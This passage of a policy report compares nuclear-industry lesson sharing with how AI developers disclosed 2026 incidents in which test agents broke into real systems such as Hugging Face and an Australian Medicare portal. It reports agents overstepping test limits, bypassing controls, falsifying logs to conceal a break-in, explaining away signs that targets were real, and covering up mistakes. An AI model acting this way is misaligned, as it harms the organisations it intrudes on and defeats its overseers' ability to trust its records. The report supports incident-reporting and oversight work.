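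Fukushima also showed that operators may not act on a lesson even when it is shared. In December 1999 a storm flooded the Blayais plant in France and disabled some of its safety pumps. The event was public, and the French operator strengthened its flood defences. The Tokyo Electric Power Company, a WANO member, still had most of Fukushima Daiichi's emergency generators and switchgear in low-lying parts of the plant when the tsunami flooded them more than eleven years later.

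## What AI developers disclose about their own safety failures

The companies that train the most capable AI models have no equivalent of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), through which American nuclear plants learn from one another's failures. In 2026 several of these companies found that their AI systems had entered other organisations' computers without permission. Competitors learned of the intrusions from public announcements, the press or a supplier that several of them happened to use.

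The systems involved were agents, AI models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves, running programs and visiting websites. Most of the incidents happened during cybersecurity evaluations, in which testers tell a model to break into a simulated network to find out how much it could help a real attacker. Testers usually switch off some of the public version's safeguards, so the test is safe only if the model cannot reach real computers. Like these testers, the Mayak experimenters of January 1958 were measuring a hazard in order to control it.

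### Disclosure lags in 2026

Several of the cases involved Irregular, a small Tel Aviv firm that runs such tests for AI developers. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, dates the incidents in Irregular's tests to May, although Anthropic puts its own earlier. The other dates below come from the companies, Australian government documents and press reports.

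| Incident | Happened | Developer learned | Told privately | Public | Lag from event (from learning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 7–13 July | Mid-July | Hugging Face | 21 July | About 1 week (1 week or less) |
| OpenAI, Australian Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | Services Australia, 10 September | Late September | 14 weeks (6 weeks) |
| OpenAI, Irregular's test | May | 29 July | Affected parties, date not given | 4 August | 2–3 months (6 days) |
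| Anthropic, first three | From April | 23–24 July | Irregular and the affected organisations, 27 July | 30 July | Up to 4 months (1 week) |
| Anthropic, fourth | January | August | Affected parties, date not given | September | About 8 months (weeks) |
| Google, Irregular's test | May | Late July | Three affected companies and US authorities, dates not given | 18 September | About 4 months (7 weeks) |
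| Meta, Irregular's test | May | Late July | Not reported | August | About 3 months (1–2 weeks) |

The longest of these lags is about eight months, compared with almost 32 years for the Mayak accident of December 1965. Most of the delay came before the developers knew about the incidents. The Medicare and Google cases are the only ones in which the public heard about an incident more than a month after the company did.

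Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, detected the intrusion itself and announced it before OpenAI said anything. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that its models were responsible and said its security team had also noticed unusual activity. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, by the programmer Willison (2026), reconstructs the events from a talk by OpenAI. Willison found that OpenAI realised its models were to blame only when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

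All the other incidents in the table came to light through reviews or warnings that followed OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic started searching its records two days later. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which found three incidents by the second day. Anthropic reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic then told Irregular, which warned its other clients. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in its own review, prompted by the Hugging Face incident.

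OpenAI's announcement helped Anthropic even though the faults were different. OpenAI's models had escaped through a previously unknown software flaw, whereas Anthropic's had reached the internet through a connection left open by mistake. Anthropic learned mainly that such a thing could happen, and that was enough to make it look. It might have looked sooner if OpenAI had known about and published an earlier case. OpenAI's agents had broken into RubyGems, a service that distributes software, in May, but OpenAI revealed this only months later, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*.

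### Why the Medicare report took so long

On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending entered a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved some non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, but the company did not tell Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, until 10 September, 29 days later. It emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Agency staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later, confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach on 19 September.

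By then OpenAI had set itself a target of publishing incidents within six business days if they were ready for disclosure, and within 12 if they needed a minor investigation. But the agency's head of information security wanted OpenAI to publish nothing about Medicare without mutual agreement. The agency was still searching its logs for other damage, so the government had reasons to want time, but this shows that the victim of an incident may favour secrecy too.

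Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) quotes his conclusion that "it is better to inform, even with partial information".

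OpenAI seems to have acted on this. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports Kwon as saying that the company now monitored models in real time during tests, which had allowed it to tell the New South Wales government about another breach within 48 hours. That is much faster than 83 days, though it is one case that OpenAI chose to mention.

### Google's silence and Anthropic's second thoughts

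Irregular told Google at the end of July that Google's Gemini model had entered three companies' systems. Google confirmed the incidents to the Wall Street Journal in September, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL’s Gemini Breached Three Real Companies During Cybersecurity Test, Says Report*. Google said that it had notified the three companies and the federal authorities, but had seen no need to tell the public because Gemini had caused no harm and had stopped each time it recognised a real company.

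Anthropic published a similar case, one of its first three incidents, in which a research model also stopped by itself after recognising that its target was real. Google's silence probably kept little practical knowledge from other developers, since Anthropic and OpenAI had described the open internet connection by 4 August. But the silence concealed how many developers the fault had affected and what a fourth company's model had done.

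Anthropic's later work also casts doubt on Google's reason for saying nothing. In a follow-up published in September, Anthropic reported restarting the research model from different points in the record of its run. In most reruns the model kept attacking, so Anthropic thought the original stop might have been luck. Google told the press that Gemini had acted appropriately but mentioned no such test.

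Anthropic also corrected its first account of the incidents. On 30 July it had judged them closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment, the effort to make a model act as its developers intend. It had largely accepted the models' written statements that they were in a simulation. After more tests, it concluded that the models had tended to explain away evidence that the internet was real and had pursued their task recklessly. Anthropic attributed the mistake partly to its wish to disclose quickly.

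A developer who read only the July account might have closed the internet connection without changing its training methods. But the correction took several weeks, and without the early account, Irregular's other clients might have kept running the faulty test in the meantime. Publishing both accounts served them better than waiting, as long as they read the second.

The July review had also missed a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic found it in August, in a set of runs it had not searched before, while gathering records for outside investigators. It then searched about 481 million records of model activity and found nothing else as serious.

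### Whether Irregular could warn its other clients

Irregular warned its other clients within days of hearing about the fault. Anthropic contacted Irregular on 27 July. In a statement of 4 August about tests by outside firms, OpenAI (2026) said that Irregular had notified it on 29 July and told it about related incidents at other developers. Google heard at the end of July. Meta also learned of its case from Irregular, according to a CNBC report relayed in Antena 3's *Un mic startup israelian, în centrul incidentelor*.

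Client confidentiality therefore did not prevent a warning. The greater problem was that Irregular had not noticed the fault, which had been letting models onto the internet since January or earlier. Each client could see only its own runs, but Irregular had records from all four, much as the Obninsk institute had information on accidents at four Soviet sites.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* gives some reasons for the failure. The intrusions happened in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually hundreds of steps into a run. Monitoring software flags many things in these records even in normal runs, because the models are supposed to carry out simulated attacks. Clients also typically want results within 48 to 72 hours. These difficulties are real, but Anthropic found its first three incidents within two days of starting to look.

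In public, Irregular was much less open. It did not name its affected clients or say how many there were. It said that it had timed its account to follow public comments from all the relevant customers, but it published this statement before Google had commented. Readers could have guessed that there was a fourth case because Irregular's website listed Google as a customer, as ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* noted.

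The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* quotes security specialists who found Irregular's account evasive. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that Irregular treated one shared cause as if it were one incident. Irregular attributed the problem to a single test scenario, in which a fictional company's name matched a real website, but Anthropic had described three incidents in three different scenarios. The open internet connection was common to all three, so another testing firm would learn more from Anthropic's account.

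Irregular gets its income from the developers whose failures it would have to describe. The UK's AI Security Institute also tests models, but it is a government body and doesn't depend on developers for income. On 28 July the institute's security monitoring detected unusual activity in a test that had started three days earlier, and the institute stopped the test within about an hour. On 3 August it told OpenAI that models from OpenAI and another developer had gone beyond the test's limits. It then published the number of events, the models' names and the times of detection, and promised an independent review. The institute had also made mistakes, giving the models internet access without clearly telling them how they could use it.

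### Outside investigations

The most detailed outside investigation so far concerns the Hugging Face incident, which OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine. They published a 91-page analysis on 26 August, the same day OpenAI released its own 37-page technical report. OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their analysis concentrates on how the agents cooperated.

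This left out an important period. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI admitted in its technical report that it had missed several signs that its models were breaking out of test environments. Most of those signs must have come before 7 July. Outsiders could therefore examine what the agents did during the incident, but the public had to rely on OpenAI's own account of its earlier failure to react. The same day, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledged that the models had bypassed controls and acted against the purpose of their tasks.

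METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader. It covers records from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with the investigators. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and both sides must agree to any extension. Anthropic has said it will give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary.

Both investigations depended on the developer's invitation. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government body, investigated major cybersecurity incidents until the Trump administration cut it in January 2025. *AI #197*, a December 2026 newsletter by thezvi, mentions that OpenAI has also started to let outside evaluators work inside the company in some form. If these evaluators can see records from internal tests, they could notice failures that the company had not found or had not asked anyone to investigate.

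### System cards and exchanges between companies

Developers usually publish a new model with a system card, a document that describes how they tested it and what went wrong. Anthropic's earlier cards had described milder versions of the behaviour behind its 2026 incidents. In one test, a model that had called price-fixing unethical later justified taking part in it. In another case, a model searched for users' credentials without permission. These descriptions were public, but Anthropic did not foresee from them how badly its models would behave in a faulty test.

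Developers also tend to publish system cards when they release products. The main model in the Hugging Face incident was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so it would not normally have had a card. Failures inside a developer may well involve unreleased models first, because developers run their newest models internally before anyone else can use them.

OpenAI and Anthropic have started to publish incidents separately. On 16 September OpenAI disclosed six cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour, including models that invented data or covered up mistakes, and said it would report such cases from then on. Anthropic plans a regular process with criteria for what it publishes and when. In October Anthropic disclosed that a model had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a real US State Department website during testing. According to Hoefer (2026), *The Incident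 Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, Anthropic had itself reported this to the government, and officials had processed none of the applications.

The published cases are a small fraction of what the companies are examining. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Mother Jones' *AI companies say they're investigating tens of thousands of rogue bot incidents* (2026) adds that most of the results were not public and none of the incidents was known to have caused tangible harm. Most are probably minor or repetitive, and publishing them all would bury the useful ones, but the developer alone decides which ones contain a lesson.

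In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic also ran their own safety tests on each other's released models, with some safeguards relaxed, and both published the results that August. Anthropic found two of OpenAI's general-purpose models too willing to help with simulated misuse, while OpenAI found that Anthropic's models often declined to answer factual questions when they were unsure. Each company could find weaknesses that the other's own tests might miss. The exercise did not cover unreleased models or accidents inside either company, so it could not have revealed incidents like those of 2026.

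The closest thing to a private channel is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. Outsiders cannot tell how much they share through it. OpenAI and Anthropic did not mention the Forum in their first public accounts of the 2026 incidents, and the warning about the faulty test went through Irregular. This is only weak evidence that the Forum played no part, since members might not discuss its exchanges in public.

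### What the law requires

California, New York and the European Union have each passed a law that makes large AI developers report serious incidents to a public authority. None of the laws requires that authority to send the full report to other developers.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | European Union: AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025 |
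| Deadline | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Who receives the report | The state's Office of Emergency Services | The state, with a new oversight office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| What other developers see | Anonymised annual summaries, from 2027 | Annual reports from the oversight office | No regular access |

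California defines a critical safety incident narrowly. It includes harm from a catastrophic risk, as well as loss of control over a model or theft of its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) if either leads to death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape control counts only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

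California officials said that the Hugging Face incident did not meet this threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. So OpenAI did not have to report the incident in California, even though it prompted most of the year's disclosures. New York's law would probably have made little difference had it been in force, because its final version follows California's definitions closely.

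One reason for a high threshold is that developers who had to report every odd action by a model might overwhelm a small state office and become less willing to look for failures. But a threshold based on injury excludes near misses like the faults at Irregular, which hurt nobody physically and were still well worth knowing about. In the nuclear industry, near misses make up much of what INPO circulates.

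The EU's definition of a serious incident covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI notified the EU authorities about Hugging Face, but GovAI points out that the EU does not require an independent investigation after such a report. Officials must also protect companies' confidential information, which limits what they can tell rivals.

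These duties apply to the developers of the largest models and do not cover many of the people who use AI agents. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026), a response to New York's new rules, argues that independent incident reporting must also cover freely available models and the tools built on them. By early 2026, people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools, many of them for finance and business. A company using one of these tools could have the same kind of accident as OpenAI or Google, and these laws would not require it to tell anyone.

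Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, and OpenAI told the parliamentary inquiry it would welcome this. In the United States, the White House's Super Intelligence Force said in October that developers must disclose incidents immediately. According to Hoefer, it assigned Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design a process for reporting them to federal officials. Three federal agencies published voluntary guidance the day after the force's first meeting. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies were still deciding what to report, when and how.

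## Ways to share safety lessons between rival or classified AI developers

The nuclear industry found several ways for plants to warn one another without revealing everything. Whether AI developers can copy these methods depends on how closely they resemble a plant like Mayak.

### Where the comparison with Mayak holds

Like the Soviet nuclear sites, the main AI developers are separate organisations that do similar work with similar equipment. They train models by similar methods, test them in similar simulated networks and sometimes hire the same contractors, so a fault at one probably exists at others. For example, agents from four developers reached the internet through Irregular's tests. Failures also recur within one company. OpenAI's agents broke into RubyGems in May 2026, the Australian Medicare portal in June and Hugging Face in July, much as Mayak overloaded one dissolver in 1962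 and another in 1965.

Both industries have also dealt with false records. In 1960 a Mayak engineer altered a log to hide an overloaded vessel. The agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to conceal the break-in by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. AI developers can keep much fuller records than a Mayak shift did, because software can save every command, but those records are little better than the 1960 log if the agent can edit them.

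Employees have reasons to keep quiet too, since an incident can delay a release or bring a lawsuit. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this account. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but staff who believe Balesni will probably tell evaluators less.

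### Where it breaks down

The physics of criticality was well understood by the 1950s. An engineer who learned that 31 litres of solution had gone critical in a vessel 40 cm wide could estimate what would happen in a different vessel. AI has no comparable theory. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very difficult to make test results informative beyond the test settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, says evaluations are becoming less accurate as the systems grow more complex. A lesson from one model may therefore be wrong for the next. Explanations of incidents can also change, as when Anthropic revised its explanation of its 2026 incidents within weeks.

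Most criticality lessons also revealed little about weapons. Advice to use narrow vessels, for example, helps prevent fatal accidents without improving the bomb. AI safety research is harder to separate from work that improves the product. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers and makes it both safer and more capable. Testers also try to get the best performance out of a model to find out how dangerous it could be. One technique they use, telling the model to think step by step, worked so well that some developers built it into their products.

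In other respects AI developers are much better placed to learn from one another. Mayak's workers lived in a closed town and could not take a job with a foreign competitor, whereas AI staff often change employers. Many of them work in California, which does not enforce most noncompete agreements. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, for example. People who move are not allowed to pass on confidential documents, but they know which approaches failed.

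Anyone can test a public AI model, and some developers also publish the weights. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, whereas no American could have inspected a tank at Mayak.

### The case for secrecy

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says some safety information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of training and computing power. Theft is a serious worry, and RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) identified 38 ways an attacker might steal a model. An account of how an agent escaped from a test can also show a thief how to break in.

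Software companies have long dealt with this problem by repairing a flaw before describing it. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. The need for a repair justifies withholding those details for weeks or months, but developers can share the general lesson in the meantime.

Delaying publication does less to prevent misuse when nobody can fix the weakness. A developer's account of how its model helped a tester plan a biological attack, for example, may be useful to criminals for years, so the case for withholding the details is strong. Other developers mostly need to know which kind of safeguard failed, and a specialist reviewer can read the rest in private.

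Competition law restricts what rivals may tell each other about prices and business plans, and a company's lawyers may prefer that its engineers say nothing. But in 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break antitrust law, and most incident reports resemble this information. An agreement to train models more slowly would carry more legal risk because competitors would be limiting what they produce. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has urged the industry to make such an agreement.

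Lawsuits are a more immediate deterrent to sharing. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Other developers may conclude that describing their own incidents will help people sue them.

American hospitals faced the same problem. Since 2005 a federal law has let them send reports of medical errors to special safety organisations without giving patients' lawyers a right to see them, though the lawyers can still demand the patient's medical records. A similar law for AI could protect a company's analysis of an incident while still letting courts obtain the original logs. As with INPO's confidentiality, the public would be unable to check whether the analysis was honest.

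The national security argument is strongest when a test relies on secret knowledge, such as how to design a nuclear weapon. Bucknall and colleagues name four risks in working with a rival state on AI safety: making everyone's models more dangerous, helping the rival catch up, exposing secrets about other technologies, and giving the rival a chance to plant hidden flaws. These risks vary greatly by subject, and some safety lessons, such as how an internet connection was left open by mistake, involve no state secrets. American weapons plants in the 1960s had at least as much reason for secrecy as AI companies do now, but they still published accounts of their criticality accidents.

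### Separating the lesson from the secret

After the Mayak accident of December 1965, a Soviet censor could have approved a short warning to other plants without revealing Mayak's location, its output or the enrichment of its uranium. The warning would have been that undissolved solids can sink when the stirrer stops and make a wide vessel go critical, so plants should use narrow vessels and have the laboratory confirm each result in writing with its batch number.

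The table does the same for the break-ins during Irregular's tests. The remedies are suggestions based on what the companies later found.

| | What other developers need to know | What the developer can withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Cause in the test system | The test computers had an open connection to the internet | Network layout, addresses and passwords |
| Cause in the model | The model explained away signs that its target was real | The commands that made the attack work |
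| Conditions | A long hacking test; in one scenario a fictional company's name matched a real website | The victims' names, unless they agree; the test questions |
| Remedy for the test system | Try to reach an outside address before each test; search old records for outside connections | Details of monitoring that would help an attacker or a model avoid it |
| Remedy for the model | Which kinds of training made the behaviour more or less common | Training data, computing power and model design |

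Developers can share the lessons about the test system while revealing almost no secret information. The lesson in the last row is much harder to share, because to explain why a model ignored the evidence, a developer may have to describe how it rewards models during training, which competitors would also like to know.

Sharing a test may be easier than sharing an explanation. Another developer could put its own models in a situation like the one Anthropic used for its reruns and count how many continue the attack, without learning how Anthropic trains its models. But the developers would have to keep the test out of public view, because models trained on the test questions can get misleadingly good results.

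### Confidential reports and a clearing house

In December 1974 a TWA airliner crashed into a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of approach instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots but not those of other airlines.

Two years after the crash, the United States had a confidential reporting system for aviation. Pilots and other staff send reports of mistakes to NASA, which removes the names and publishes the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates flying, generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. Accidents and crimes do not qualify.

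A similar system for AI staff would reduce the fear of punishment, which may have kept two Mayak operators quiet in 1953. It would be harder to run than the aviation system, because the FAA can promise leniency on penalties it imposes itself. An AI employee mainly fears the employer, and the employer fears several regulators and private lawsuits. Removing names would also hide less, because the United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a handful of frontier AI developers, so readers could often guess which developer a report described.

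A clearing house collects confidential accounts from rival companies, rather than from individuals, removes the sensitive details and shares the general lesson with all of them. METR, one of the two research organisations that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, has already done something similar for a report in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models and read unpublished evidence about the danger of agents causing harm inside the company. METR gave each company a private report. The companies decided which of their unpublished evidence METR could make public, but had no editorial control over its conclusions. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, though developers give it free use of their models.

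This arrangement requires rivals to trust METR but not each other. A company can still hold back the evidence that others most need, and a private report to one developer does not warn the rest.

Removing detail from an incident report can also remove the lesson. A developer who read only Irregular's account of the 2026 break-ins might have checked the company names in its tests and left the internet connection open. A clearing house would therefore need engineers who understand the incidents well enough to decide which details to cut.

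### Outside investigators and embedded evaluators

An outside investigator can find things that a developer would leave out of a report. METR has also shown that a reviewer can be given confidential material and still publish criticism. In May 2026, it reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risks from AI that automates research and published its finding that the assessment did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026).

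But such reviews are often short. The Hugging Face investigators initially had two days at OpenAI's offices and eventually got six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, said the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

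Embedded evaluators would have more time, because they work inside the company for weeks or months. In September 2026 Amodei pledged to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. By November the two companies had agreed quite different terms. The table combines details from the companies, the evaluators and press reports.

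| Developer | Evaluator | Subject | Time and staff | Main limit on publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and company practices | Six people | Anthropic can redact narrow categories; METR can object publicly |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Not reported | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers | Six people, four months | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential material |
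| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not reported | Not reported |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks | Nothing on models used only inside OpenAI |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Monitoring and repairing training runs | Not reported | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |

Anthropic's agreement with METR comes closest to the pledge. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* says METR's staff have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

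Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds the design because evaluators may also work for other companies. For similar reasons, METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the embedded team sees. This compartmentalisation protects Anthropic's secrets, but if the embedded team finds a fault that OpenAI is likely to share, it may have to publish the finding before METR's staff at OpenAI can use it.

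OpenAI gave its evaluators much less access. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi points out that the evaluators cannot read the company's internal messages, and that none of them will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. OpenAI also decides which employees Apollo's team can interview. Apollo can publish what an employee says only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If the dismissed researchers are right that staff are afraid, this rule will make staff even more cautious.

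Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work as essential. Explaining those limits at least tells readers what Apollo could not examine.

Money is another difficulty. Anthropic will pay directly for embedded work by the consultancy Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites an open letter in which evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. INPO depends on the industry too, but every American nuclear utility belongs to it, so losing one member's goodwill would hurt it less than losing a client would hurt a small firm.

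### Classified programmes

None of these arrangements would work well if the failure were a state secret, and some AI work is already classified. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for scientists at the three American nuclear weapons laboratories. If an agent misbehaved on a classified system like this, METR could not simply publish what happened.

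Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that private companies could not protect the most powerful models from Chinese spies and that the US government would have to take charge. Later that year, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended an AI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued against a centralised AGI project because China would notice it and might sabotage it before it succeeded. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), leaned against centralisation, partly because it would concentrate power.

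A single project would put the records of several rivals in one place, and the government could order every team to fix the same fault. But Mayak and Tomsk-7 belonged to one ministry and still had similar accidents. A secret project would also lose advantages that AI developers now have over Mayak, because outsiders could not test its models and its staff would find it harder to leave and talk about their work.

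Secret programmes could share lessons if some safety staff had security clearance for all of them. Los Alamos and Livermore, rival American weapons laboratories, have long reviewed each other's warhead designs in secret. Since 1958, British and American weapons scientists have shared classified information in joint working groups. AI developers could similarly send a few engineers from one programme to another after each serious failure, with permission to tell both programmes what went wrong.

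A security clearance lets reviewers see classified work, but it doesn't let them make anyone act on what they find. Engineers at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, spent years warning that a fire or crash could set off some older weapons. The Air Force kept one of these weapons, the SRAM missile, on bombers ready for take-off until 1990, when the dispute reached Congress and the newspapers. AI reviewers with clearance would probably need the authority to stop a test, or direct contact with someone who has it.

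### The US–China incident channel

Cleared staff cannot move between the American and Chinese programmes, so the two governments have started with a simpler measure, agreeing after a summit in September 2026 to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from both sides, except that the White House called the technology "super intelligence" and Beijing called it AI. In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the countries were still establishing the channel, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik.

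The governments have not said publicly what would count as an incident, and specialists who spoke to VOA had different ideas. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. Triolo added that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents.

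Earlier nuclear agreements also set reporting thresholds that a chain reaction in one room at Mayak would not have met. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other immediately about any accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. A convention adopted after Chernobyl requires countries to report nuclear accidents whose radiation may cross a border. A channel for AI developers with a similar threshold could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but Chinese engineers would not learn through it about a faulty test in California, nor would Californian engineers learn about one in China.

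Exchanging safety practices could do more to spread such lessons. Bessent said he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release. Bucknall and colleagues think it is harder for rivals to cooperate on tests than on ways to verify each other's claims or on shared protocols, which include common standards for reporting incidents. Protocols are relatively safe to share because they mostly contain what both sides already know, but this also means they may do little to spread the lesson of a new failure.

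In the early 1960s, the United States shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Both countries wanted to avoid an accidental war, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. Instructions for checking that a test computer has no internet connection would be just as easy to share, but an explanation of why a model attacked a real company would probably be harder.
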